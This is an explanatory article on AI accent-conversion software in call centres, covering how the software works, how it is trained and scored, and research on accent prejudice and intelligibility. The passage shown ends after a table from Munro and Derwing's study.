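# Whose preferences an AI should serve when it changes a worker's accent for customers

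## Changing a worker's accent during a live call

Accent conversion software shifts a speaker's pronunciation towards another accent during live speech, while keeping their words and, as far as it can, their voice. Vendors also call it accent translation, softening, masking or neutralisation. Its best-known use is in call centres, where it makes workers in countries such as India and the Philippines sound more American or British to customers.

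Everybody has an accent, which is a pattern of pronunciation that listeners connect with a region, a social class or a first language. It covers individual sounds, such as how a speaker forms a "t" or a "v", as well as stress, rhythm and pitch. A prestige accent is one that a society treats as correct, educated or neutral, and in international business that usually means a standard American or British accent. Demand for accent conversion comes partly from customers who have trouble following an accent they seldom hear, and partly from accent prejudice, which is judging a speaker's competence, honesty or worth by accent rather than by what the speaker says. The software changes the sound in the same way in both cases.

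### One call and the people it affects

Suppose a customer in Ohio phones her mobile network about a charge she does not recognise, and a worker in Hyderabad answers. His employer is an outsourcing company that runs the call centre. The network is the client firm, which pays the employer to look after its customers, and part of that payment depends on short calls and good ratings.

The customer wants someone to explain the charge and remove it if it is wrong. She would rather not have to keep asking the worker to repeat himself. She may also want to deal with an American, or at least not with an Indian, though this has nothing to do with the bill. The worker wants her to understand him the first time, because repetition lengthens the call and long calls count against him. He also wants to get through his shift without abuse. He may care a good deal about sounding like himself, or hardly at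 all when he is speaking to a stranger for six minutes.

The employer wants short calls, good ratings and more people to choose from when it hires. These motives appear in a customer story from Sanas, a Californian start-up that makes accent-conversion software, about its work for Teleperformance, the French group that is the world's largest call-centre operator. Sanas says the priority in India is comprehension and the opportunity in Latin America is a broader pool of recruits. The client firm wants to keep the customer and to pay less than it would for a call centre in the United States.

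These wishes usually align. If the customer hears "fifty dollars" when the worker said "fifteen", all four lose. The wishes conflict when the customer understands every word but still rates the worker lower for his accent, or when the worker would rather keep his own accent but his ratings would drop if he did. They also conflict when the employer wants the software on for every worker, including those whom customers already understand well.

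People who aren't on the call also have a stake in whether the worker's accent is changed. Customers will hear Indian accents less often, which matters to other speakers of Indian English, some of whom are the customers' neighbours. Applicants whose accents used to keep them out of call-centre work may now be hired, while people who spent years acquiring an American accent may find that it earns them less. Call-centre workers in North America are also affected because they compete for the same contracts.

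The makers of accent-changing software have to decide whose wishes it should serve. Its alignment target, meaning what they build it to serve, could be people's stated wishes, such as a customer's request for "someone I can understand". It could be their informed wishes, such as what the customer would ask for if she knew that a bad line, not the accent, had cut out half the sentence. It could also be their interests, such as getting the customer's bill corrected and protecting the worker's livelihood, or a set of agreed rules that limits what any one party may ask for. These targets can conflict, and engineers and managers partly decide which the system will serve before the first call, when they choose the recordings, scores and controls.

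### From accent classes to software

When American and British companies began moving telephone work to India and the Philippines around 2000, employers trained new recruits to change their accents. Recruits practised vowels, consonants and stress in "voice and accent" classes, and some took calls under Western names. Indian trainers often described the goal as a "neutral" accent. In the Philippines, where schools have taught American English since the colonial period, trainers taught an American accent from the start.

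Accent training is slow and does not work for everybody. It also requires workers to change how they speak. Freethink's *Startup breaks through "accent barrier" with real-time translator* quotes Andres Perez Soderi, Sanas's chief financial officer, as saying from the founders' own experience that "forcing a different accent on yourself is uncomfortable". With conversion, workers speak as they normally do and software adjusts their accent.

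Sanas filed for its patent on 27 August 2021, according to GreyB's summary of the patent, *Real-Time Accent Conversion Model*. Sanas launched its product in 2022. By the time it received the US patent, more than 10,000 workers in India and the Philippines were using the software, according to Speech Technology's *Sanas' Accent Mitigating Tech Gets a US Patent*.

The technology reached a much wider public in early 2025, when Teleperformance began installing Sanas's software, together with noise cancellation, in Indian centres that handle support for some of its international clients. Thomas Mackenbrock, the company's deputy chief executive, justified the move on grounds of intelligibility, or how much of a speaker's words a listener understands. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), that it is sometimes hard to hear and understand an Indian worker on the line.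 Teleperformance's clients include Apple, Samsung and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but heise online's *AI helps call center employees to speak without an accent* pointed out that the company had not explained which clients' calls go through the software.

Teleperformance had also invested in the supplier, Sanas. TechSpot put the investment at $13 million, part of a plan to spend up to €100 million on AI partnerships in 2025. The company also intended to extend the tool to its staff in Africa, Latin America and the Philippines, according to *Teleperformance launches accent translation AI for Indian agents* (2025). Floyd March (2025) reported the same week, in *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents*, that competitors were already using similar products.

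### From the microphone to the customer's ear

Sanas's patent application, *Real-Time Accent Conversion Model* (2022), describes one design. The product on sale may differ, but the design's main steps match those in the research literature. The software runs on the worker's computer as a "virtual microphone". It takes sound from the headset, alters it, and passes it to the calling program, which treats it as ordinary microphone input.

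The program first cuts incoming speech into short pieces, each 160 milliseconds long in Sanas's example. Research systems then divide the speech into shorter frames. In *PHONOS*, Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a live converter from Indian to American English that uses fifty 20-millisecond frames a second, each shorter than most consonants.

Next the software separates pronunciation from the identity of the voice. One neural network assigns each frame a code for the speech sound in it; PHONOS has 200 codes. Another network represents the speaker's timbre as a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. In principle, the software can then change either one without changing the other.

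The system converts the accent by substituting codes. Many Indian speakers of English, for example, make a "t" with the tongue curled back. A third network learns from examples which code an American speaker would likely produce in the same position, and outputs that code instead. A synthesiser then combines the new codes with the speaker embedding and rebuilds the audio, often by way of a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.

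All of this has to happen quickly enough not to disrupt conversation. Sanas's application gives a range of 50 to 700 milliseconds for the delay and uses 200 as an example. PHONOS needs 241 milliseconds on a graphics card, of which 80 are spent filling a chunk of audio, 120 waiting to hear what comes next, and the rest on computation. On an ordinary processor, it needs 370. Nechaev and Kosyakov (2024), in *Non-autoregressive real-time Accent Conversion model with voice cloning*, report a lower figure of 52 milliseconds, but that is the average time for generating the audio and excludes the time spent collecting it.

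The waiting matters because the way people form a sound depends on the sound that follows. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement*, using word error rate, which is the number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Unconverted speech had an error rate of 18.3%. Their system, which runs 0.8 seconds behind the speaker, reduced this to 14.1%. When they removed the look-ahead from the later stages of the system, the rate rose to 33.5%, which is worse than leaving the speech unconverted.

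An alternative design would transcribe the worker's words and have a synthetic voice read out the text. Sanas rejects this design in its patent application because it is slower and loses the brief pauses, changes of pitch and signs of emotion that carry information on a call about a disputed bill. TechSpot described the software at Teleperformance as turning text into speech, but the patent application is better evidence of the intended design, and its claims specify a "non-text" representation of the sounds. Engineers do commonly use transcripts when training these systems, to identify the sounds the speaker was aiming for.

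### Recordings that do not exist

Engineers training a network to turn Indian English into American English would ideally have thousands of sentences, each recorded by the same person in both accents with the same timing. Hardly anyone can make such recordings, so researchers generate the second version artificially.

Quamer and colleagues started with about 250 hours of English speech from 25 Indian speakers. A text-to-speech program read the transcript of each sentence in an American accent. The researchers matched the American sounds to the Indian speaker's timing, handling silences separately because pauses disrupt the alignment, and resynthesised the result in that speaker's voice. The live system learns to imitate these synthetic recordings, which keep the speaker's words, rhythm and voice but have American sounds.

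Nguyen and colleagues took their model of correct pronunciation from a single native speaker. They converted that speaker's 13,000 recorded sentences into other voices, drawn from a set of 100, to get about 65,000 utterances that differ in timbre but share "one specific native-like pronunciation". In its application, Sanas also allows one representative speaker to stand for the target accent, and notes that the output will then tend to sound like that speaker. This is hard to reconcile with keeping the worker's voice, though Sanas presents it as a way to reduce processing and delay, and its current developer page, *Accent Translation*, promises to keep the speaker's natural voice.

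Newer methods rely less on matched pairs. *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion* (2026) uses a bank of target-accent sounds taken from sentences that need not match the speaker's. An adjustable weight sets how far the output moves towards those sounds, so a worker or an employer could in principle ask for only a little conversion.

The recordings used to train a synthesiser affect its output even when no accent change is requested. Quamer and colleagues ran Indian English through their synthesiser, which had learned mainly from native speakers, with the accent-changing network left out. An automatic classifier put 13.5% of the original clips in a native accent category, but 57.5% of the reconstructed ones. The word error rate rose from 11% to 35%, compared with a rise from 5% to 7% for American speech.

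Adding the accent-changing network brought the error rate for Indian speakers back down to 24%, still more than twice that of the untouched recordings. This shows that software can remove an accent while making the words harder to recognise. Commercial products may not garble Indian English this much, because the test used only four speakers and one small speech recogniser, and the team built PHONOS to disguise speakers' origins for privacy.

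Other systems do better. *TokAN* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error rate fell from 15.8% to 9.2% across seven accents, and from 11.6% to 5.9% for Hindi speakers. But TokAN converts recorded sentences, and the team did not test it on live speech. The three papers used different recognisers and test sentences, so any ranking is rough, but their results fit the finding from the look-ahead experiment that a system makes fewer mistakes when it can wait for more of the sentence.

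Pfeifenberger and Zhang (2026), two inventors at Sanas, write in *System and Method for Automatic Alignment of Phonetic Content* that existing accent-changing systems may give inaccurate or inconsistent results for accents that differ greatly from their training data. As patent applicants, they have a reason to criticize earlier technology, but any such errors would most affect workers whose accents are rarest in that data.

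### What counts as a good conversion

Researchers score converters with speech recognisers, accent classifiers and human raters. Each brings in somebody's idea of good speech. For TokAN, Bai and colleagues went further and trained the system on two of these scores directly. In a final stage of training the system produces twelve versions of each sentence, and the training strengthens whatever the higher-scoring versions did. The score is

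reward = (1 − word error rate) + 0.5 × P(US or England),

where P is the probability that an accent classifier assigns to those two labels taken together.

In the formula, raising P by 0.1 is worth as much as removing five errors per hundred words. Suppose one version of a sentence has an error rate of 10% and a P of 0.99, while another has an error rate of 5% and a P of 0.6 because it keeps more of the speaker's accent. The first scores 1.395 and the second 1.25, so the training favours the first, which is less accurate but sounds more American. In practice, the two goals did not conflict on average, since this stage lowered the error rate from 9.9% to 9.2%. It also made the output slightly less similar to the speaker's own voice, which the formula does not take into account. TokAN is a research system, and nothing indicates that Sanas or its competitors use this reward.

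Researchers choose which accents count as "native", and their choices differ. Bai and colleagues rewarded two of the classifier's sixteen accent labels in training, but counted five as native in evaluation, adding Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Quamer and colleagues used the same classifier and counted eight. Nechaev and Kosyakov told their 53 human raters to treat British and American accents as native and all others as non-native, which, taken literally, makes a Canadian accent non-native.

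For the TokAN tests, Bai and colleagues chose a speech recogniser trained only on native English to simulate how a listener perceives non-native speech. It therefore represents a listener with little experience of other accents. A customer in Ohio who grew up in Chennai might find the original speech easier to follow than the converted version, but the score would not reflect that.

Automatic measures of sound quality are similarly biased. In the PHONOS tests, a program that predicts listeners' ratings gave the original American recordings 4.84 out of 5 and the original Indian ones 3.86. Twenty human listeners rated the same recordings nearly equally, at 3.92 and 3.83. Quamer and colleagues suspect that the program was trained on too little speech of this kind. Another program scored Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic output above the real recordings of non-native speakers. An engineer who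 tuned a converter to such a measure would be correcting for a defect that human listeners barely noticed.

Classifiers can also overstate success. After conversion by PHONOS, the classifier placed 97% of clips in a native accent. Human listeners rated accentedness, or how far speech departs from the accent they expect, on a nine-point scale. Their ratings fell only from 5.0 to 4.1, and they gave genuine American recordings 3.9. Bai and colleagues found a clearer case in VEVO, an earlier system they tested for comparison. Its output scored 95.5% for native accent but often contained the wrong sounds, with a word error rate of 28.9%, nearly double that of the unconverted speech.

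Changing a worker's accent without changing their voice is difficult, even for software that separates voice from pronunciation. In the TokAN and PHONOS experiments, stronger accent removal came with lower similarity to the original speaker. Both teams suspect that pronunciation is part of what makes a person recognisable. The software may therefore be unable to fully satisfy a worker who is happy to lose their accent but wants to keep their voice.

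These studies used few human raters. Nguyen and colleagues had ten, Quamer and colleagues had twenty, and Bai and colleagues had twenty-five. The raters judged recorded clips for qualities such as naturalness, accent and voice similarity, but they weren't customers trying to resolve a problem such as a disputed bill. The studies also didn't ask the speakers whether they liked how they sounded after the change.

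### The target accent and the off switch

Whoever designs the system must choose which accent customers hear. Sanas's developer page lists two output accents, US and UK. Vonage, which sells accent conversion as part of its call-centre service, aims for what Cliff Cibelli, in *Voice AI in the Contact Center*, calls a "neutral mid-Atlantic-sounding voice". Cibelli, who markets the product, says the company deliberately leaves the conversion imperfect and slightly robotic because it wants customers to understand the worker, not to believe the worker is local. Quamer and colleagues are more careful with the word "neutral", stating that all speech has an accent and that General American is simply the target they chose.

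The technology allows a choice of target accent. *AccentCanvas* (2026) notes that much recent research converts speech towards native American English, but it presents a single model that can also give native speakers a requested second-language accent. Vendors offer American and British output because they expect their buyers, who are employers and client firms, to pay for it.

Sanas's application gives the worker the controls. Its sample window has a menu for choosing the output accent and a toggle for turning the conversion off. An employer that installs the software across a call centre could let workers use the toggle, lock it, or make using the accent conversion a condition of the job. The code is the same in each case, so whether the worker's preference counts depends on who sets the permissions.

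### Changing the customer's voice for the worker

Accent conversion can also change how the customer sounds to the worker. Sanas's application describes software that sits between the calling program and the worker's headset, so that a worker in India hears an American customer in Indian-accented English. A call could use both conversions at once.

In March 2026 Krisp, a competitor of Sanas, announced a product for call centres that changes the customer's accent before the speech reaches the worker. Only the worker hears the altered version. Krisp argues that this reduces workers' effort, because many of them listen all day in a second language to accents from everywhere and have to ask customers to repeat themselves. Cibelli holds that the difficulty is usually greater for customers, since workers get daily practice with different accents and most customers do not. Both claims come from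 companies with something to sell, but both can be true, because practice may make a worker better at understanding accents without making a shift less tiring.

The software that changes a worker's accent for customers converts it towards a named prestige accent, but Krisp names no target for its listener-side technology, which it describes as clarifying sounds that listeners commonly mishear. Krisp reports the best results for Indian, Filipino, Latin American, African and Mandarin Chinese accents. These are largely the accents that the worker-side products were built to change, which suggests that the developers had speakers from the same regions in mind, this time as customers or colleagues.

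When the software changes the customer's accent, the worker benefits as the listener. The employer also benefits if calls get shorter, which Krisp uses as a selling point. The customer has no menu or toggle because the software runs inside the worker's application and she never hears what it does to her voice.

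## How listeners judge people by accent

Employers who install accent conversion expect customers to treat a worker differently once he sounds American. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea since 1960 by recording one person speaking in two ways and asking listeners what they think of each "speaker". People seldom admit to accent prejudice and may not notice it in themselves, so these experiments are better evidence of it than surveys. The experiments also resemble accent conversion because only the accent changes.

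### The Montreal experiment

Wallace Lambert and three colleagues at McGill University invented the matched-guise test to learn what English-speaking and French-speaking Montrealers thought of each other. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* reprints their account of the procedure. They chose two and a half minutes of French philosophical prose, prepared an English translation, and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions. Each man's two recordings were his "guises". Two other men read one version each, to give the listeners practice and help hide the fact that each bilingual man spoke twice.

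Listeners therefore heard ten recordings, alternating between French and English, with each man's two guises as far apart as possible. The experimenters told them they would hear ten voices, five in each language, and did not mention that four of the men would speak twice.

The listeners were two groups of college students from the Montreal area, one English-speaking and one French-speaking. They rated each voice for traits such as height, good looks, leadership, intelligence, dependability, kindness, ambition and likability. The English-speaking students generally rated the men more favourably in English than in French. The French-speaking students did too, on more of the traits than the English-speaking students did. They rated the men as kinder and more religious when speaking French, but less intelligent and less dependable.

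Lambert and his colleagues concluded that the French-speaking students had absorbed the whole community's stereotype of French speakers. If listeners had preferred their own group, each group of students would have favoured its own language.

Researchers still find people who mark down their own accent. In *Regional language effects on accent perception and language attitude* (2026), Cantonese speakers in mainland China rated Cantonese-accented English low for status and competence, although they knew the accent well and found it quite attractive. A call-centre customer with an Indian accent may therefore think less of a worker with the same accent.

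### What the test controls for and what it misses

Because the same man reads the same text, a difference between his two ratings cannot come from a deeper voice or a better argument. This only works with speakers who can pass as native in both varieties, according to Schiffman's university teaching notes on the experiment. When researchers cannot find such speakers, they often record different people for each accent, which gives them less control over other differences between the recordings.

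The Montreal experiment compared two languages, and other researchers soon used the method to compare accents within one language. This brings a new difficulty, because a speaker who puts on an accent may exaggerate it, and listeners would then be rating a caricature of the accent.

Soukup, a linguist at the University of Vienna, doubts that listeners must be kept from knowing that they are hearing the same speaker twice. Lambert and his colleagues reported no sign that any listener had noticed the repeated voices, but Soukup points out that they gave no direct evidence for this, such as answers from the listeners themselves. While preparing a study in Oman, she tried out her recordings on one speaker's nephew, who lived in the same house as her. He recognised his aunt in both recordings, but still rated her as much less educated, though slightly more likeable, when she spoke Baluchi, a minority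 language, than when she spoke Arabic. This is an anecdote about one listener, but it suggests that a person can know that two voices belong to the same speaker and still judge them differently.

Other critics object to letting one way of speaking stand for a whole group. Most people vary their speech with the setting, and bilingual speakers often switch languages within a conversation. Soukup cites a 1970 review by Agheyisi and Fishman, who faulted matched-guise studies for assuming that each population has a single variety of its own. Many call-centre workers, for example, speak one way to customers and another to colleagues.

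The setting is also artificial. A student rating a stranger's leadership from a recorded passage has little except the voice to go on, and may fall back on a stereotype that would matter less with other evidence. A customer has more to go on, such as whether the worker has found the mistake in her bill.

Ratings can also understate prejudice. Roessel and Schoel (2020), in *Modern notions of accent-ism*, question researchers' reliance on considered judgements. Non-native accents often provoke immediate negative reactions, but listeners who have time to think may hold back to avoid seeming prejudiced. A study may therefore find equal ratings even when listeners are prejudiced.

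### Calls to landlords

Classroom ratings have no consequences for the listener. John Baugh, an African American linguist at Stanford, tested whether accent affects decisions that matter after he had difficulty renting a flat near San Francisco. He grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak three varieties of American English: the standard one, African American Vernacular English, and Chicano English, which is associated with Mexican Americans.

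For *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999), Baugh telephoned landlords who had advertised apartments in regional newspapers. He called each landlord three times, once each in African American Vernacular English, Chicano English and Standard American English, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He gave a different name and return number each time but always opened by saying, in the same words, that he was calling about the apartment in the paper. The researchers recorded whether the landlord agreed to show it to him.

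| Area | White share of population, 1990 | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 61.9% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 58.3% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 63.1% | 48.3% | 31.9% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 70.1% | 28.7% | 21.8% |

The last three columns give the percentage of requests that led to an appointment. In Woodside, which was almost entirely white, Baugh got an appointment 70% of the time in standard English and 22% of the time in Chicano English. In East Palo Alto, where white residents were a minority, standard English had the lowest success rate and African American Vernacular English had the highest. The pattern is consistent with landlords reacting to the ethnic group they heard in the voice. A general preference for "correct"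 speech would not produce this reversal between the two towns, and neither would difficulty understanding the caller, unless landlords a few miles apart differed greatly in what they could understand.

Purnell and colleagues also checked whether the three guises were convincing. They mixed Baugh's recordings with those of 20 other speakers and asked 421 Stanford students to identify each speaker's ethnicity and sex. The students identified even his least successful guise correctly just over 80% of the time. In another experiment, listeners could identify the dialect from the word "hello" alone, so a landlord could have formed an impression before Baugh mentioned the flat.

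Baugh made all the study's calls himself and knew what he was testing, so he may have unintentionally sounded less hopeful or less friendly in some guises. He used the same opening sentence in every call, but the rest of each conversation could vary. The study also assumes that chance would produce a 50% success rate, though there is no clear reason to expect landlords to agree as often as they refuse. The comparison between guises does not depend on that assumption, however, and the gap of more than 40 percentage points in Woodside is hard to explain by tone of voice.

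### The size of the penalty

Baugh's calls involved only one man and one part of California, so meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a better idea of the typical effect. Most recent meta-analyses are about hiring. In the experiments they cover, raters hear applicants give the same or equivalent answers in different accents, then rate how competent, likeable or employable each one seems.

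*Do ethnic, migration-based, and regional language varieties put applicants at a disadvantage?* (Schulte, Basch and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with a total of 3,615 raters. It measured the gap in ratings between standard and non-standard speakers in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely ratings vary. The gap was 0.70 for competence, 0.51 for whether the rater would hire the person, and 0.17 for warmth.

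These figures are easier to picture with two applicants, one with a standard accent and one without. If accent made no difference, each would get the higher rating half the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.70 means that the standard speaker is rated more competent about 69 times in 100, and the gap for warmth means that the same speaker is rated warmer about 55 times in 100. Listeners may therefore think a speaker with a non-standard accent is less competent but like that person almost as much as a standard speaker.

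Researchers usually separate ratings of status, which cover intelligence, education, competence and social class, from ratings of solidarity or warmth, which cover friendliness, honesty and likability. An early meta-analysis of 20 studies added a third group, dynamism, for how lively and energetic a speaker seems. It found a particularly strong effect of accent when speakers were compared with those who had an American broadcasting accent, which is close to what accent-conversion companies sell.

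Two other meta-analyses of hiring found nearly the same overall penalty. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at 0.47 of a standard deviation, from 4,576 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) estimated it at 0.46, from 7,596. These estimates are not independent, because teams reviewing the same field will have used many of the same experiments. Still, the penalty does not seem to depend much on how a team selects its studies.

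Spence and colleagues examined whether raters penalised accents out of prejudice or out of a practical concern that colleagues and customers would not understand the applicant. The bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, which fits the practical explanation. But applicants whom raters found harder to understand did not suffer a significantly larger penalty. The penalty was larger when the gap in perceived status was bigger. Maindidze and colleagues also found no significant role for ease of understanding. In their study, stereotypes of accented applicants as incompetent predicted the bias better than stereotypes of them as cold.

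This evidence of prejudice is not conclusive. Both teams compared results across experiments that also differed in their accents, jobs and raters, and such comparisons can easily miss a real effect. The raters were also assessing applicants, not relying on their help to get something done, and missing a few words matters less when a listener only has to form an opinion of the speaker.

The two explanations may work together. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (2026) found that hard-to-follow speech went with a larger drop in employability ratings among listeners who believe that an accent reveals what a speaker is like and that speakers can control their accent than among other listeners. Listeners with these beliefs seem to have blamed the speaker for their own difficulty in understanding. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding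 needs a test designed for it.

### Which accents and which speakers

Meta-analyses disagree about whether the size of the penalty depends on the type of accent. Spence and colleagues found more bias against foreign accents than regional ones. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jessica Spence goes further, saying there was no prejudice between regional accents, such as American and British English. Maindidze and colleagues found that the type of accent made no significant difference.

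The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of a regional accent. Standard American and standard British English are both prestige accents, which may explain why raters treat them alike. Accents within one country can differ much more in prestige.

The Accent Bias in Britain project, led by Queen Mary University of London with the University of York, asked people to rate accents from their names alone, such as "Cockney" or "Birmingham English". People tended to mark down working-class and ethnic accents and rate standard middle-class speech highest. Researchers had asked the British public similar questions for about fifty years, and over that time the ranking had lasted but the gap between top and bottom had shrunk.

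Real voices produced much smaller differences in ratings than accent labels did. Listeners who heard recordings of candidates interviewing for a job at a law firm still rated working-class and ethnic London accents significantly lower, especially if the listeners were older, lived in southern England or came from a higher social class. A survey about "Indian accents" may similarly exaggerate how customers would react to a particular worker, because the label brings only the stereotype to mind.

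The listener's country and the occasion also matter. *Where does a 'foreign' accent matter?* (2020) compared how German, Spanish and Singaporean listeners reacted to British, American and Dutch-accented English in an audio tour, a lecture and a job pitch. Accent had no significant overall effect on how much status listeners gave the speaker, but it made a small difference in certain combinations of audience and setting. The study shows that a foreign accent is not always a disadvantage, but it is weak evidence of how strongly American customers react to call-centre workers, because a Dutch accent does not carry the same associations as an Indian or Filipino one.

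Listeners often judge women more harshly than men for their accents. Spence reports that raters favoured women with standard accents over other women but judged men equally whatever their accent. She suggests that people expect women to be good communicators and penalise those who seem not to be. Maindidze and colleagues also found a stronger bias against women, particularly when most of the raters were women. An Australian National University policy brief describes research in which listeners of all ages gave below-average scores to women with non-Anglo accents, while men's backgrounds made no difference to their scores. Men can be penalised too, since Baugh got fewer than half as many appointments in Woodside when he changed dialect in the landlord study.

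### Whether listeners believe accented speakers

When a worker tells a customer that he has removed a charge, he needs her to believe him. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) reported in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* that a foreign accent makes a statement seem less true, even when the listener has no reason to distrust the speaker. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2010), Lev-Ari said this might affect "people taking calls in foreign call centers", among others.

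*Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, by Lev-Ari and Keysar, reports that native English speakers found statements less believable when they were read in a foreign accent. Listeners rated the truth of 45 pieces of little-known trivia, such as "Ants don't sleep", read by three native speakers, three people with a mild foreign accent and three with a heavy one. They had been told that the speakers were only reading out statements from a native speaker, so doubts about what foreigners know should not have affected the ratings. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that listeners had mistaken the effort of understanding for a sign that the statement was false. Listeners who became aware of where the difficulty came from could correct for a mild accent, but not for a heavy one.

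Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete review several attempts in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (2024). Souza and Markman first added background noise to the recordings, which should also reduce belief if the effort of listening is the cause, but the noise made no difference. They then repeated the original design with Brazilian and Korean speakers and found no effect of accent. Stocker tested four accents in Switzerland and also found no effect. Some teams partly confirmed the original finding.

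Lev-Ari and Boduch-Grabka published a successful follow-up in 2021. British listeners trusted statements less in Polish-accented English than in a native accent, but the gap narrowed if they had listened to the Polish accent beforehand. Barlow and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, closely repeated that study, following a plan registered in advance. Neither the accent nor the earlier listening affected what people believed, and FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Barlow and colleagues note that their listeners understood the Polish speakers as well as the native ones, so the experiment does not rule out the original explanation that listeners mistake difficulty in understanding for a sign of falsehood.

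Lorenzoni and colleagues had 60 Italians listen to 40 speakers, half of them native. The other half had strong foreign accents and came from 16 countries, so that listeners could not easily get used to any one accent. Each participant heard only native or only foreign voices, which made the contrast between "us" and "them" less obvious. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the truth of new statements at 3.58 in native voices and 3.50 in foreign ones, which was not a significant difference. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but its results do not support a large one.

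A separate group of Italians rated the same 40 voices on 11 traits and scored the foreign speakers lower than the native speakers on eight. On a seven-point scale, foreign speakers scored 4.69 for competence and 4.14 for honesty, compared with 5.20 and 4.72 for native speakers. None of these ratings helped predict which statements people believed. Listeners could therefore think a speaker less honest without doubting the statement more, at least when the subject was trivia and nothing depended on the answer.

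Courtroom experiments show more of an effect than the trivia experiments. *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases* (2025) reviews several of them. In one British matched-guise study, people found an eyewitness more accurate and credible in a standard accent than in a Birmingham or multicultural London one. In American research, defendants who spoke African American Vernacular English received more guilty verdicts than those who spoke standard English. The difference may arise because a witness vouches personally for what he says, unlike someone reading trivia aloud. A call-centre worker does some of each, such as when he reads a balance from a screen and then promises to correct it.

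The newest experiment of this kind found the opposite. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,000 people in the UK an AI-generated video of a woman accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Half heard her with a British accent and half with an Indian one. The researchers expected the Indian accent to make her less convincing, but viewers thought the Indian-accented video was more reliable and less likely to be fake, and they were slightly more inclined to think the politician guilty.

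Spearing and colleagues suggest that British viewers were better at noticing artificial speech in an accent they knew well. Their evidence is tentative. They used only one synthetic voice for each accent, so viewers may have been reacting to some other difference between the two voices. If they are right, customers who would accept an Indian accent as genuine might distrust a converted American accent that sounds slightly wrong.

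### When judgements affect decisions

Queen Mary University of London reports that when the British project's team asked lawyers and professional recruiters to assess the quality of candidates' answers, they judged the answers on quality and disregarded accent. The researchers add that this was a controlled setting, and that accent may still matter in other parts of professional life, such as decisions about who "fits in" at a firm.

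Professional experience alone does not seem to explain the lawyers' success. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) reports that Schulte and colleagues found no evidence that human resources managers, or raters who themselves spoke a non-standard variety, were less biased than other raters. The task is a more likely explanation. The British lawyers judged an answer, whereas many of the experiments in the meta-analysis asked for an opinion of the person. Schulte recommends structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer assesses the content of the replies.

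Accent prejudice is thus well established in how people judge speakers. It appears in several countries, even among people who share the accent, and affects judgements of ability more than of warmth. Its effect on behaviour is much less consistent. Baugh's landlords could turn a caller away within seconds, without giving a reason or learning anything else about him. The lawyers were given an answer and told to assess it. A customer on a support call can judge the worker by whether he solves her problem, which is a better basis than his accent, but nobody tells her to do so.

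## Whether an accent makes speech harder to understand

The best argument for accent conversion is that a customer must understand a worker's answer before she can judge him by it. A customer who hears "fifty" when the worker said "fifteen" is worse off whatever she thinks of his accent. How much conversion this justifies depends on how often accents cause such mistakes, which the strength of an accent doesn't predict well.

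### Three measures of accented speech

Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing, two researchers in Canada, published the best-known experiment on this question in 1995. They revisited it, with comments and new analyses, in *Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Pronunciation Teaching and Research* (Levis, Derwing and Munro, 2022). They distinguished intelligibility (how much a listener takes in), comprehensibility (how easy the speech feels to understand) and accentedness (how strong the accent seems). People tend to treat all three as the same thing when they call an accent hard to understand.

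Munro and Derwing recorded ten graduate students who were native Mandarin speakers and had learned English after puberty, plus two native speakers of Canadian English. Each speaker looked at a cartoon about a hunting trip and told the story in their own words. The researchers cut three clips from each recording, averaging about eleven words. Eighteen native English speakers heard each clip once, wrote down exactly what they heard, and rated it from 1 (extremely easy to understand) to 9 (impossible). Four days later they heard the clips again and rated the accent from 1 (none) to 9 (very strong). The intelligibility score was the percentage of words they wrote correctly.

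Listeners wrote down the Mandarin speakers' clips without a mistake 53% of the time. All eighteen listeners got the same five clips completely right, and all five came from Mandarin speakers. Listeners made nearly three times as many mistakes per speaker with the Mandarin speakers as with the Canadians, but over a third of those mistakes were trivial, such as leaving out a small grammatical word or correcting the speaker's grammar.

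Listeners spread their accent ratings fairly evenly from 2 to 8, while 64% of their comprehensibility ratings fell between 1 and 3. Even the five clips that everyone transcribed perfectly received a wide range of accent ratings. Munro and Derwing calculated the correlations between the three measures for each listener. A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together perfectly.

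| Measures compared | Listeners with a significant correlation | Size of those correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Accentedness and comprehensibility | 17 of 18 | 0.41 to 0.82 |
| Comprehensibility and intelligibility | 15 of 18 | 0.44 to 0.90 |
| Accentedness and intelligibility | 5 of 18 | 0.37 to 0.48 |

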